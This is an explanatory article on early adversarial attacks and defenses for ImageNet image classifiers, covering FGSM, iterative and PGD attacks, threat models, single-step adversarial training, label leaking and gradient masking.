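# Early ImageNet adversarial defenses, from single-step adversarial training to feature denoising

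## ImageNet, adversarial attacks and kinds of attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. With images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial defenses are methods that help a classifier resist such inputs. Researchers first developed them on small datasets, chiefly MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). In 2016 they began to try them on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as either and where training a single model already takes a lot of computation.

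### The ImageNet task

ImageNet is a database of photographs organized by the nouns in WordNet, an English lexical database. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research on classifiers uses only the subset from an annual competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has a single correct label. Some of the classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

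For each image, a classifier assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label gets the highest probability, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the five highest. The competition ranked its entrants by top-5 error. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that Inception v3, the network used in much of the early defense work, reached 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5 accuracy on unaltered images.

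### The perturbation budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, correctly classified a photograph as a panda. After a change to each pixel no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with high confidence. Random noise does far less damage, even at a much larger magnitude, so the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

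To compare attacks fairly, researchers fix a perturbation budget in advance. This budget, written ε, is the most that the attacker may change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. At ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 may move anywhere between 104 and 136, and a value of 250 may move between 234 and 255, where the scale ends. The limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the attacker may alter all of them at once. This is a bound on the L∞ norm, or max norm, of the perturbation. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write ε = 4 as 4/255.

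A perturbation limit of ε = 16 recurs in early ImageNet work. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept to ε ≤ 16 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all, while attacks within that range still cause many errors. A limit above half the pixel scale would make the test meaningless, because an attacker could then turn any photograph into a uniform gray square, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

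A real attacker does not have to keep to a per-pixel limit and might rotate the picture or paste something into the background. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the limit matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a well-defined test that a model should pass first, because a classifier that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

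### One step: the fast gradient sign method

J(x, y) is the model's loss on an image x with correct label y. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y, so the loss is high when that probability is low. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximizes J(x + δ, y) while keeping every component δᵢ between −ε and +ε.

Finding the exact maximum is hard, because a deep network is a complicated function. The shortcut is to treat the loss as a straight line near x:

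J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th pixel value. The sum falls apart into separate terms, one per pixel value, and the attacker can maximize each on its own. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, δᵢ = −ε. Only the sign of the gradient matters, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

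x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The same approximation explains why such small changes are enough. If an image has n pixel values and the derivatives have average size m, the predicted rise in the loss is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. A color image 300 pixels on a side has 270,000 values, and FGSM changes all of them in the direction that raises the loss, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

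FGSM needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a linear classifier, it is the strongest attack within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network it is only an approximation, so the results on ImageNet are weaker, with a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. A larger budget barely helps over that range. A likely reason is that the slope at the original image is a poor guide to the loss sixteen units away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

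### Many steps: the iterative method and PGD

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the slope after each one. In "Adversarial examples in the physical world", Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method:

1. Start from the clean image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
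4. Clip the result, so that no value is more than ε from the clean image or outside 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

They set α = 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to change by the full 16 units.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, changes only the starting point. The attacker first adds random noise within the budget and then iterates as before:

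x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn at random from [−ε, +ε]

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image with the nearest permitted one. With a per-pixel budget, this is the same clipping as in step 4. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, found the name "projected gradient descent" confusing because the older iterative method also projects.

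A random start lets the attacker run the search several times from different places and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

That conjecture overrated the version of PGD in common use. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so the attack can't tell how to change the image. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing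 its predictions. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Croce and Hein also found that PGD's loss stops rising after a few iterations at most step sizes, so a high step count is weak evidence of a strong attack.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

The attacks so far are untargeted: the attacker lowers the probability of the correct class and accepts any wrong answer. On ImageNet that can yield dull results, such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed aiming at the class that the model considers least likely for the clean image, which usually has nothing to do with the real content. A dog might become an airplane. For a target class t the attacker lowers the loss for t, so the sign in the formula flips:

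xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, t)))

The subscript t is still the step number. The one-step version takes a single step of size ε with the same minus sign. Other researchers choose the target at random.

The attacker's goal affects how a defense scores. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a husky so that the model will label it "airplane", and the model labels it "wolf" instead. The targeted attack has failed, but the model is still wrong. A defense can therefore have both a low targeted success rate and low accuracy on the same images. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but not vice versa, so targeted attacks are easier to defend against.

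An attacker who wants any misclassification can still use targeted attacks, by trying several target classes and keeping whichever works. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack with a targeted version that tried nine likely wrong classes in turn. On an ImageNet model at ε = 4, the untargeted attack left 32.0% of images correctly classified and the targeted version left 27.7%.

### What the attacker knows

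Researchers evaluating a defense also have to state how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and all its parameters, and can compute exact gradients. The basic forms of FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks.

An attacker with query access can submit images and observe the model's outputs but cannot see inside the model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides these attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. An attacker with access to scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and observing how the scores change. An attacker can also use the outputs to train a copy of the target model, called a substitute.

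Some attackers cannot query the target. They compute adversarial examples on their own models and hope that these also fool the target. This often works because networks with different architectures and training data tend to share errors. In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues write that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. An example that fools several source models at once is more likely to transfer.

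Mądry and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker, using a single CIFAR-10 model they had trained to resist attacks at ε = 8.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on natural images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
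| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |

Someone who had tried only the first of the transfer attacks would have thought the model almost invulnerable.

An attacker may know every parameter of a classifier but be unaware of its defense, such as a filter applied to each image first. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this "zero-knowledge" attacker, whom any defense should beat as a bare minimum. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the opponent knows how the system works and to keep secret only what the owner can easily replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image. The demanding test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defense is completely specified and designed to exploit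 knowledge of it.

In principle, a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands weaker kinds, since a white-box attacker could submit the same images. In tests, however, a transfer or query attack sometimes succeeds more often than a white-box one. Carlini and colleagues treat that as strong evidence of gradient masking.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most direct defense is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues gave it a compact mathematical statement:

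min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss (J above), and E for the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging permitted perturbation of each image, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters for which even that perturbation does little harm. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify it.

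In practice, the trainer runs an attack against the current model for each batch of images, replaces the images with the results, and updates the parameters as usual. Danskin's theorem supports this method: for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Real networks are not quite smooth and attacks find only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. The guarantee can still fail because the maxima are approximate. Training with FGSM replaces the inner maximum with a linear estimate, and a model can have a low loss on those examples but a high loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

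PGD approximates the maximum better but takes more compute. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass per image, and each attack step adds about one more of both. Training with n steps therefore takes roughly n + 1 times as much compute, which is twice as much for a one-step attack and 21 times as much for a 20-step attack. For their ImageNet work, Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines with 32 images on each for around 150,000 updates, or about 240 million image presentations. A 20-step attack on every one would have added 4.8 billion forward and backward passes. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Mądry and colleagues could use seven steps.

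### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. What one would like to know is the share for which no permitted perturbation works. An attack that succeeds settles the matter for that image, because the adversarial example is there to inspect. An attack that fails settles nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. So the measured figure can only equal or exceed the true one:

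true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any particular attack

The last three rows of the table show the bound for the same model falling from 56.1% to 50.0% to 45.8% as the white-box attack improves. Croce and Hein found similar drops in other models. They ran a fixed set of four attacks on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One ImageNet model had a reported robust accuracy of 33.38% at ε = 4, but they measured 27.6%.

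They counted an image as broken if any of the four attacks broke it. Two attacks with the same average success may fool a model on different images, so a score that uses only the attack with the better average would miss some of the failures. Carlini and colleagues suggest further checks on the attack itself. Doubling the number of steps should not raise its success rate by much, and a very large perturbation budget should reduce the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays above that level, the attack is probably at fault.

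A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget for a given image, and the proof applies only to the images it covers. By early 2019, such proofs existed for some ImageNet classifiers, but only for small perturbations, and the best defenses without proofs had far higher estimated robustness.

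## Single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, 2016

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained on single-step attacks. The resulting model classified single-step adversarial images almost as well as clean ones, but iterative attacks still defeated it almost completely.

### The training recipe

Each of the 50 machines handled its own batch, and one update of the network, Inception v3, went as follows:

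1. Read 32 images from the training set.
2. Compute an adversarial version of 16 of them, using the network's current parameters.
3. Replace those 16 images with their adversarial versions and leave the other 16 clean.
4. Update the network on the mixed batch.

The loss gives the two halves of the batch different weights:

Loss = [ Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) over clean images + λ · Σ L(x′ᵢ, yᵢ) over adversarial images ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

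Here m = 32 is the batch size, k = 16 is the number of adversarial images and λ = 0.3 is the weight of each one. The adversarial images contribute 4.8 of the denominator's 20.8, so they make up half the batch but only 23% of the weight in the loss. When the team varied k, four adversarial images in 32 raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 29.7% to 65.8%, and sixteen raised it to 75.4%. Replacing all 32 added only another 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%.

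The team made each adversarial image by taking a single step toward the least likely class, an attack that does not use the correct label. They chose it after comparing several single-step methods over 90,000 updates. Training with steps toward the least likely class, or toward a random class, gave about 72% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 and lowered clean accuracy by half a point or less. Networks trained with random noise instead scored about 32% on the same test, compared with 36.7% for a network with no special training.

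The team also had to vary the size of the perturbation, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. The paper does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a single-step attack moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so the network was never trained on anything smaller. In hindsight, this was a warning that the network had apparently learned to cope with only one particular kind of noise, since a network that could withstand any perturbation up to 16 would also withstand one of 4.

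The remedy was to draw a new ε for each image by taking the absolute value of a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at ±16. About 72% of the perturbations are then smaller than 8, and the average is about 5.8.

Other training choices had smaller effects. The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Adding adversarial images later than that barely changed accuracy on clean images but lowered it by up to 4 percentage points on strongly perturbed ones. Turning off dropout or label smoothing, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, raised accuracy on adversarial images by 1 to 1.5 points and lowered it on clean images by 0.1 to 0.5.

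### Why clean and adversarial images shared a batch

Earlier adversarial training used small networks without batch normalization. A batch-normalization layer rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, it uses running averages collected during training. Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalization for ImageNet but found that, when using it, every batch had to contain both clean and adversarial images.

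The paper did not explain why mixing clean and adversarial examples in each batch mattered. One plausible explanation is that it avoids a mismatch between training and testing. If all-clean batches alternated with all-adversarial ones, the batch normalization layer would normalize each kind by its own statistics during training but by a blend of the two at test time. With mixed batches, the network trains with roughly the same blend that it uses at test time.

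This explanation requires clean and adversarial images to have different statistics, and later measurements support this. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found significantly different running means and variances in two ImageNet networks, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) argues that, because of this difference, a single set of statistics is inaccurate for a mixture, and proposes a separate batch-normalization layer for the adversarial images.

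In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues saw almost no difference between half-adversarial and fully adversarial batches, but they measured it only with a single-step attack. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found a large difference when they trained a much deeper network on a 30-step attack at ε = 16 and tested it with a targeted attack of 2,000 steps. Accuracy under attack was 20.9% with clean images in the batches and 39.2% without them. When they kept the clean images but normalized them separately from the adversarial ones, accuracy was 38.3%.

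However, the statistics may not be the only cause. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports high clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet with shared statistics, as long as clean and adversarial images each have their own scale and offset.

### Results under single-step and iterative attacks

The table gives the share of validation images that Kurakin and colleagues' networks classified correctly (top-1). The team ran the tests with iterative attacks slightly earlier in training, so clean accuracy differs slightly between the two sets of tests.

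| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
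| Iterative, untargeted | Standard | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The defense worked well when tested only against the single-step attack. At ε = 16, it raised top-1 accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% and top-5 accuracy from 57.2% to 91.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. On smaller datasets, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it reduces overfitting, which helps when data are scarce but not on ImageNet, where models make many errors even on their training images.

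Against single-step attacks, the defended network scored higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. This is odd because an attacker with a budget of 8 can also use a perturbation of 2, so a good attack cannot get weaker as its budget grows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later listed this pattern among the signs of gradient masking.

Taking many small steps toward the same least likely class removed nearly all the gain from adversarial training. At ε = 16, the defended network classified 1.5% of images correctly and the undefended one 0.7%. Even at ε = 2, adversarial training raised accuracy by less than six percentage points. Under the untargeted iterative attack, the defended network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one at every ε. Its 23.2% accuracy under that attack at ε = 16 is far above its true robust accuracy, which can be no higher than the 1.5% measured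 under the targeted attack.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried larger networks. Adding two Inception blocks raised single-step accuracy at ε = 2 from 73.5% to 75.4% and reduced the loss of clean accuracy to 0.6 points. In another series of experiments, they multiplied the number of filters in every layer by factors from 0.5 to 2. At double width, the defended network was nearly as accurate on single-step adversarial images as on clean ones. Extra width generally helped against iterative attacks too, but every network remained far less accurate on those images than on clean ones. Changing the activation function (the nonlinear function applied after each layer) also had little effect at large values of ε, where the best alternative classified 2.4% of images correctly at ε = 16.

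The team also tried training on iterative adversarial examples, but this took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. They published no figures for these runs, so it is hard to tell whether model size, the attack settings or the clean images in the batches caused the failure. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with seven-step training on CIFAR-10 the following year, and other teams made multi-step training work on ImageNet from 2018.

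Plain single-step training remains unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an FGSM-trained network whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, though it still resisted FGSM. Researchers have repaired much of this weakness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Croce and Hein's set of four attacks.

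### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues ran into a stranger problem when they trained on ordinary FGSM, which uses the correct label. The attack made the images easier to classify:

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

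At ε = 8, an attack that should have lowered accuracy raised it by 12 points. The team called this effect label leaking and attributed it to FGSM's use of the correct label, as well as the image, to compute the perturbation. Suppose the perturbation for "beagle" tends to have a different texture from the one for "teapot". Training would then reward the network for answering "beagle" whenever the beagle texture is present, and recognizing a regular texture may be easier than recognizing a dog. The network also influences the textures, because they come from its own gradients. FGSM uses the correct label again at test time, so the network can use the texture to identify the class.

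They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the correct label but misclassifies one made from the same original image without it. They re-examined an older MNIST classifier by Goodfellow and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused far more errors than the leaking prevented.

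To remedy this, Kurakin and colleagues proposed keeping the correct label out of the attack. For testing, they recommended replacing it with the network's most likely predicted class. This did not work for training, where the resulting network scored 40.0% under FGSM at ε = 16, barely above the 36.7% of an undefended one. For training, they recommended the step toward the least likely class or a random class. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

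*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) departs from the advice on training and uses FGSM, arguing that a defense needs strong examples. It reports that FGSM does more damage than either targeted step, both to normally trained networks and to networks trained on any of the three attacks. But a network can learn to weaken the attack during training, so an attack's strength against a normally trained network is not enough to determine which attack to train on.

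### A competing explanation and cascade training

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) gives a different account of the effect. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class step scored 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, against 92.3% on clean images. No training perturbation had used a correct label, so the network could not have learned during training to infer the label from FGSM's perturbations.

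Their explanation concerns the shape of the loss. Write s for the sign of the gradient at the clean image, which is the direction FGSM takes. As the attacker moves along it, the slope of the loss is

d/dε J(x + εs, y) = Σᵢ sᵢ · gᵢ(x + εs)

At ε = 0 every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the loss rises at first. The gradient may change direction at larger ε, and if the sum becomes negative, a longer step in the same direction lowers the loss. Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image, averaged over 128 CIFAR-10 images. After single-step adversarial training, the correlation dropped quickly as ε increased and was slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training on single-step examples.

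The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The negative correlation was small and varied greatly between images, and the loss can fall without dropping below its value on the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet results also only partly fit the account. When their network was trained on the least-likely-class step, its accuracy under FGSM rose with the budget, from 72.9% at ε = 2 to 76.2% at ε = 8, but never exceeded the 76.3% on clean images. On ImageNet, adversarial accuracy far exceeded clean accuracy only when the training attack used the correct label. Both mechanisms may well have contributed.

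The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the network infers the label from the perturbation, an attack that does not use the label solves the problem. If training has distorted the loss surface so that a single step moves in the wrong direction, changing the label leaves the network as vulnerable as before. The iterative results favor the second explanation, since the network with no apparent leak still fell to 1.5%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes an idea related to the first explanation, likening the later collapse of single-step training to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a learned response.

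Na and colleagues also proposed a defense, cascade adversarial training. They train one network with single-step adversarial training and compute iterative adversarial examples on it. They then train a second network on those examples, together with single-step examples computed on the second network itself. This exposes the second network to iterative perturbations without recomputing them at every update. An optional loss term penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of a clean image and its adversarial version.

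The table shows their results for 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They did not test the method on ImageNet. The last column gives the number of images, out of 100, that withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to look for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4 |
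| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 5 |
| Cascade with distance penalty | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15 |

Cascade training more than tripled accuracy under the iterative attack, but without the distance penalty it made almost no difference under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* confirmed the claims but found them modest. It reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget just under 4, compared with more than 70% for the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues.

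### What transfer seemed to promise

Although their network failed against iterative attacks, Kurakin and colleagues thought it might still be safe from an attacker who could not see its parameters. To measure how often adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, they used 1,000 images and four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. Their transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the source network that also fool the target network.

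The transfer rate between the two copies of Inception v3 at ε = 16 was 56% for FGSM, 46% for the untargeted iterative attack and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack, which fooled its own source network more than 99% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, and inferred that single-step attacks were the best choice for an attacker without access to the target. Since adversarial training protected against single-step attacks and iterative ones transferred poorly, the defended network would have indirect protection against both.

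The gap between the attacks depends partly on which images are counted. When the attacker submitted every image without first checking it on the source network, the target's error rate was 52% for FGSM and 51% for the untargeted iterative attack. The iterative least-likely-class attack raised the error rate only to 32%, from about 22% on clean images.

A larger weakness is that all four networks had ordinary training. Kurakin and colleagues tested their defended network only on examples computed from that network, and they assumed it would also resist examples computed from others. Na and colleagues found a different pattern on CIFAR-10 when they tested a network with single-step adversarial training on examples from a second network trained the same way. Its accuracy was 28.5% on iterative examples at ε = 16 and 82.7% on single-step examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) refuted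 the 2016 assumption directly on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The 2016 network misclassified 26.6% of its own single-step examples but up to 40.8% of those transferred from other models.

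## Gradient masking and ensemble adversarial training, 2017

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the 2016 network was vulnerable to transferred examples because single-step training had rewarded it for generating weak adversarial examples. They proposed taking some of the training examples from other networks instead.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step training minimizes the loss only at the image that one gradient step produces, not at the worst permitted perturbation. Write L(step) for the loss after that one step and L(max) for the highest loss anywhere within the budget. A sufficiently flexible network can bring the training loss down in two ways:

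Robust solution: L(step) ≈ L(max) ≈ 0

Degenerate solution: L(step) ≪ L(max)

In the robust solution, the single-step attack fails because no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. In the degenerate solution, it fails even though other allowed perturbations would raise the loss much more. The training loss is low in both cases, so the training objective doesn't favor the robust network.

A one-dimensional example shows how a network can reach the degenerate solution. Suppose the loss climbs steeply a few units to the right of an image, but a small ripple at the image makes the loss slope upward to the left. The gradient points left, so FGSM takes its full step of 16 units in that direction, where the loss is low. The harmful perturbation on the right still exists, but FGSM misses it. This effect is called gradient masking, and here the training process itself produces it.

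Tramèr and colleagues found that the 2016 network produced weaker single-step adversarial examples than an undefended network did. They tested the examples on an undefended Inception-ResNet v2, which misclassifies 19.6% of clean images. Examples computed on an undefended Inception v3 raised its error to 38.0%, while those computed on the 2016 network raised it only to 30.8%. If the 2016 network had merely overfit by memorizing the look of its training perturbations, it would still have produced perturbations that fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues compare this weakening of the attack to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers wanted.

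*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) also notes that once the gradients mislead the attack, it stops producing useful adversarial examples for the network to train on.

### Diagnosing the 2016 network

Tramèr and colleagues measured how close the single step toward the least likely class came to the worst case. Nobody can compute L(max) exactly, so they used the loss that an iterative attack reached and called the quotient the approximation ratio:

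approximation ratio = L(step) / L(iterative attack)

Over 1,000 random test images, the ratio averaged 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the 2016 network. It fell from 17% to 8% for Inception-ResNet v2, which they also trained with the 2016 recipe. They took 19% as a sign that the step was a good candidate for training, which seems generous, since the step reaches only about a fifth of the attainable loss. The true ratios may be lower still, because the iterative attack can miss the maximum, and the drop in the ratio is more informative than either value.

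They also compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after adversarial training. If two perturbations both move every pixel value by the full ε, their cosine similarity is the share of values on which their signs agree minus the share on which they disagree. On that reading, 0.13 means agreement on 56.5% of the values and 0.02 means agreement on 51%, barely better than coin tosses. (Iterative perturbations do not move every value by the full ε, so the conversion is rough.)

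The gradient was larger on average in the 2016 network than in the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss surface, which would have been a good sign, does not seem to explain why the attack was weak. Plots of the loss around individual images showed that the surface curved sharply close to the image and that the gradient was a poor guide to the surface farther out.

The transfer test needed no assumptions about the loss surface. Tramèr and colleagues computed single-step adversarial examples at ε = 16 (16/256 of the pixel range) from 10,000 test images. The 2016 network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of the adversarial examples computed on itself, and 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception v4. The transferred examples therefore raised its error by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the examples computed on itself.

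The same thing happened on MNIST, where the approximation ratio for two of the convolutional networks fell from 17% and 25% to 0% after adversarial training. A network with input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training, kept a ratio of 8%, but the same network without it fell to 1%. Random deletions presumably make the perturbations more varied and so harder to suppress. Tramèr and colleagues did not try input dropout on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy considerably.

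### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading curvature sits close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · r, where each rᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

The random step changes each pixel value by at most α and the gradient step by at most ε − α, so the total change is at most ε. The attack still needs only one gradient computation.

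They set α to half of ε. At ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 first moves to 112 or 128. The attacker then computes the gradient at this noisy image and moves every value by another 8. If the gradient's sign matches the random step, the value ends at 104 or 136, which is 16 units from where it started. If not, it returns to 120. The random signs are almost unrelated to the gradient, so about half of the pixel values end up unchanged.

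On a well-behaved network this should be a bad bargain. If the loss were a straight line with derivatives gᵢ, the predicted rise would be

α · Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ + (ε − α) · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The first sum averages to zero because the signs are random. With α = ε/2, the second term is half of the ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| that FGSM achieves. The attacker accepts half the predicted increase in loss in exchange for computing the gradient at a better point.

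On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the version that steps toward the least likely class. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified and includes a two-step gradient attack for comparison.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
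| Inception v3, single-step training (2016) | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step made the attack stronger on all five networks, so some roughness near the image is normal. On the 2016 network, it raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The attack with the random step was also stronger there than two gradient steps, which led Tramèr and colleagues to conclude that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions. The conclusion does not extend to their own single-step-trained network, Inception-ResNet v2, on which two gradient steps were stronger.

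R+FGSM mainly helps a white-box attacker, because its examples transfer less well than those from plain FGSM. The 2016 network misclassified 31.4% of the R+FGSM examples computed on Inception v4, compared with 36.3% of the plain FGSM examples.

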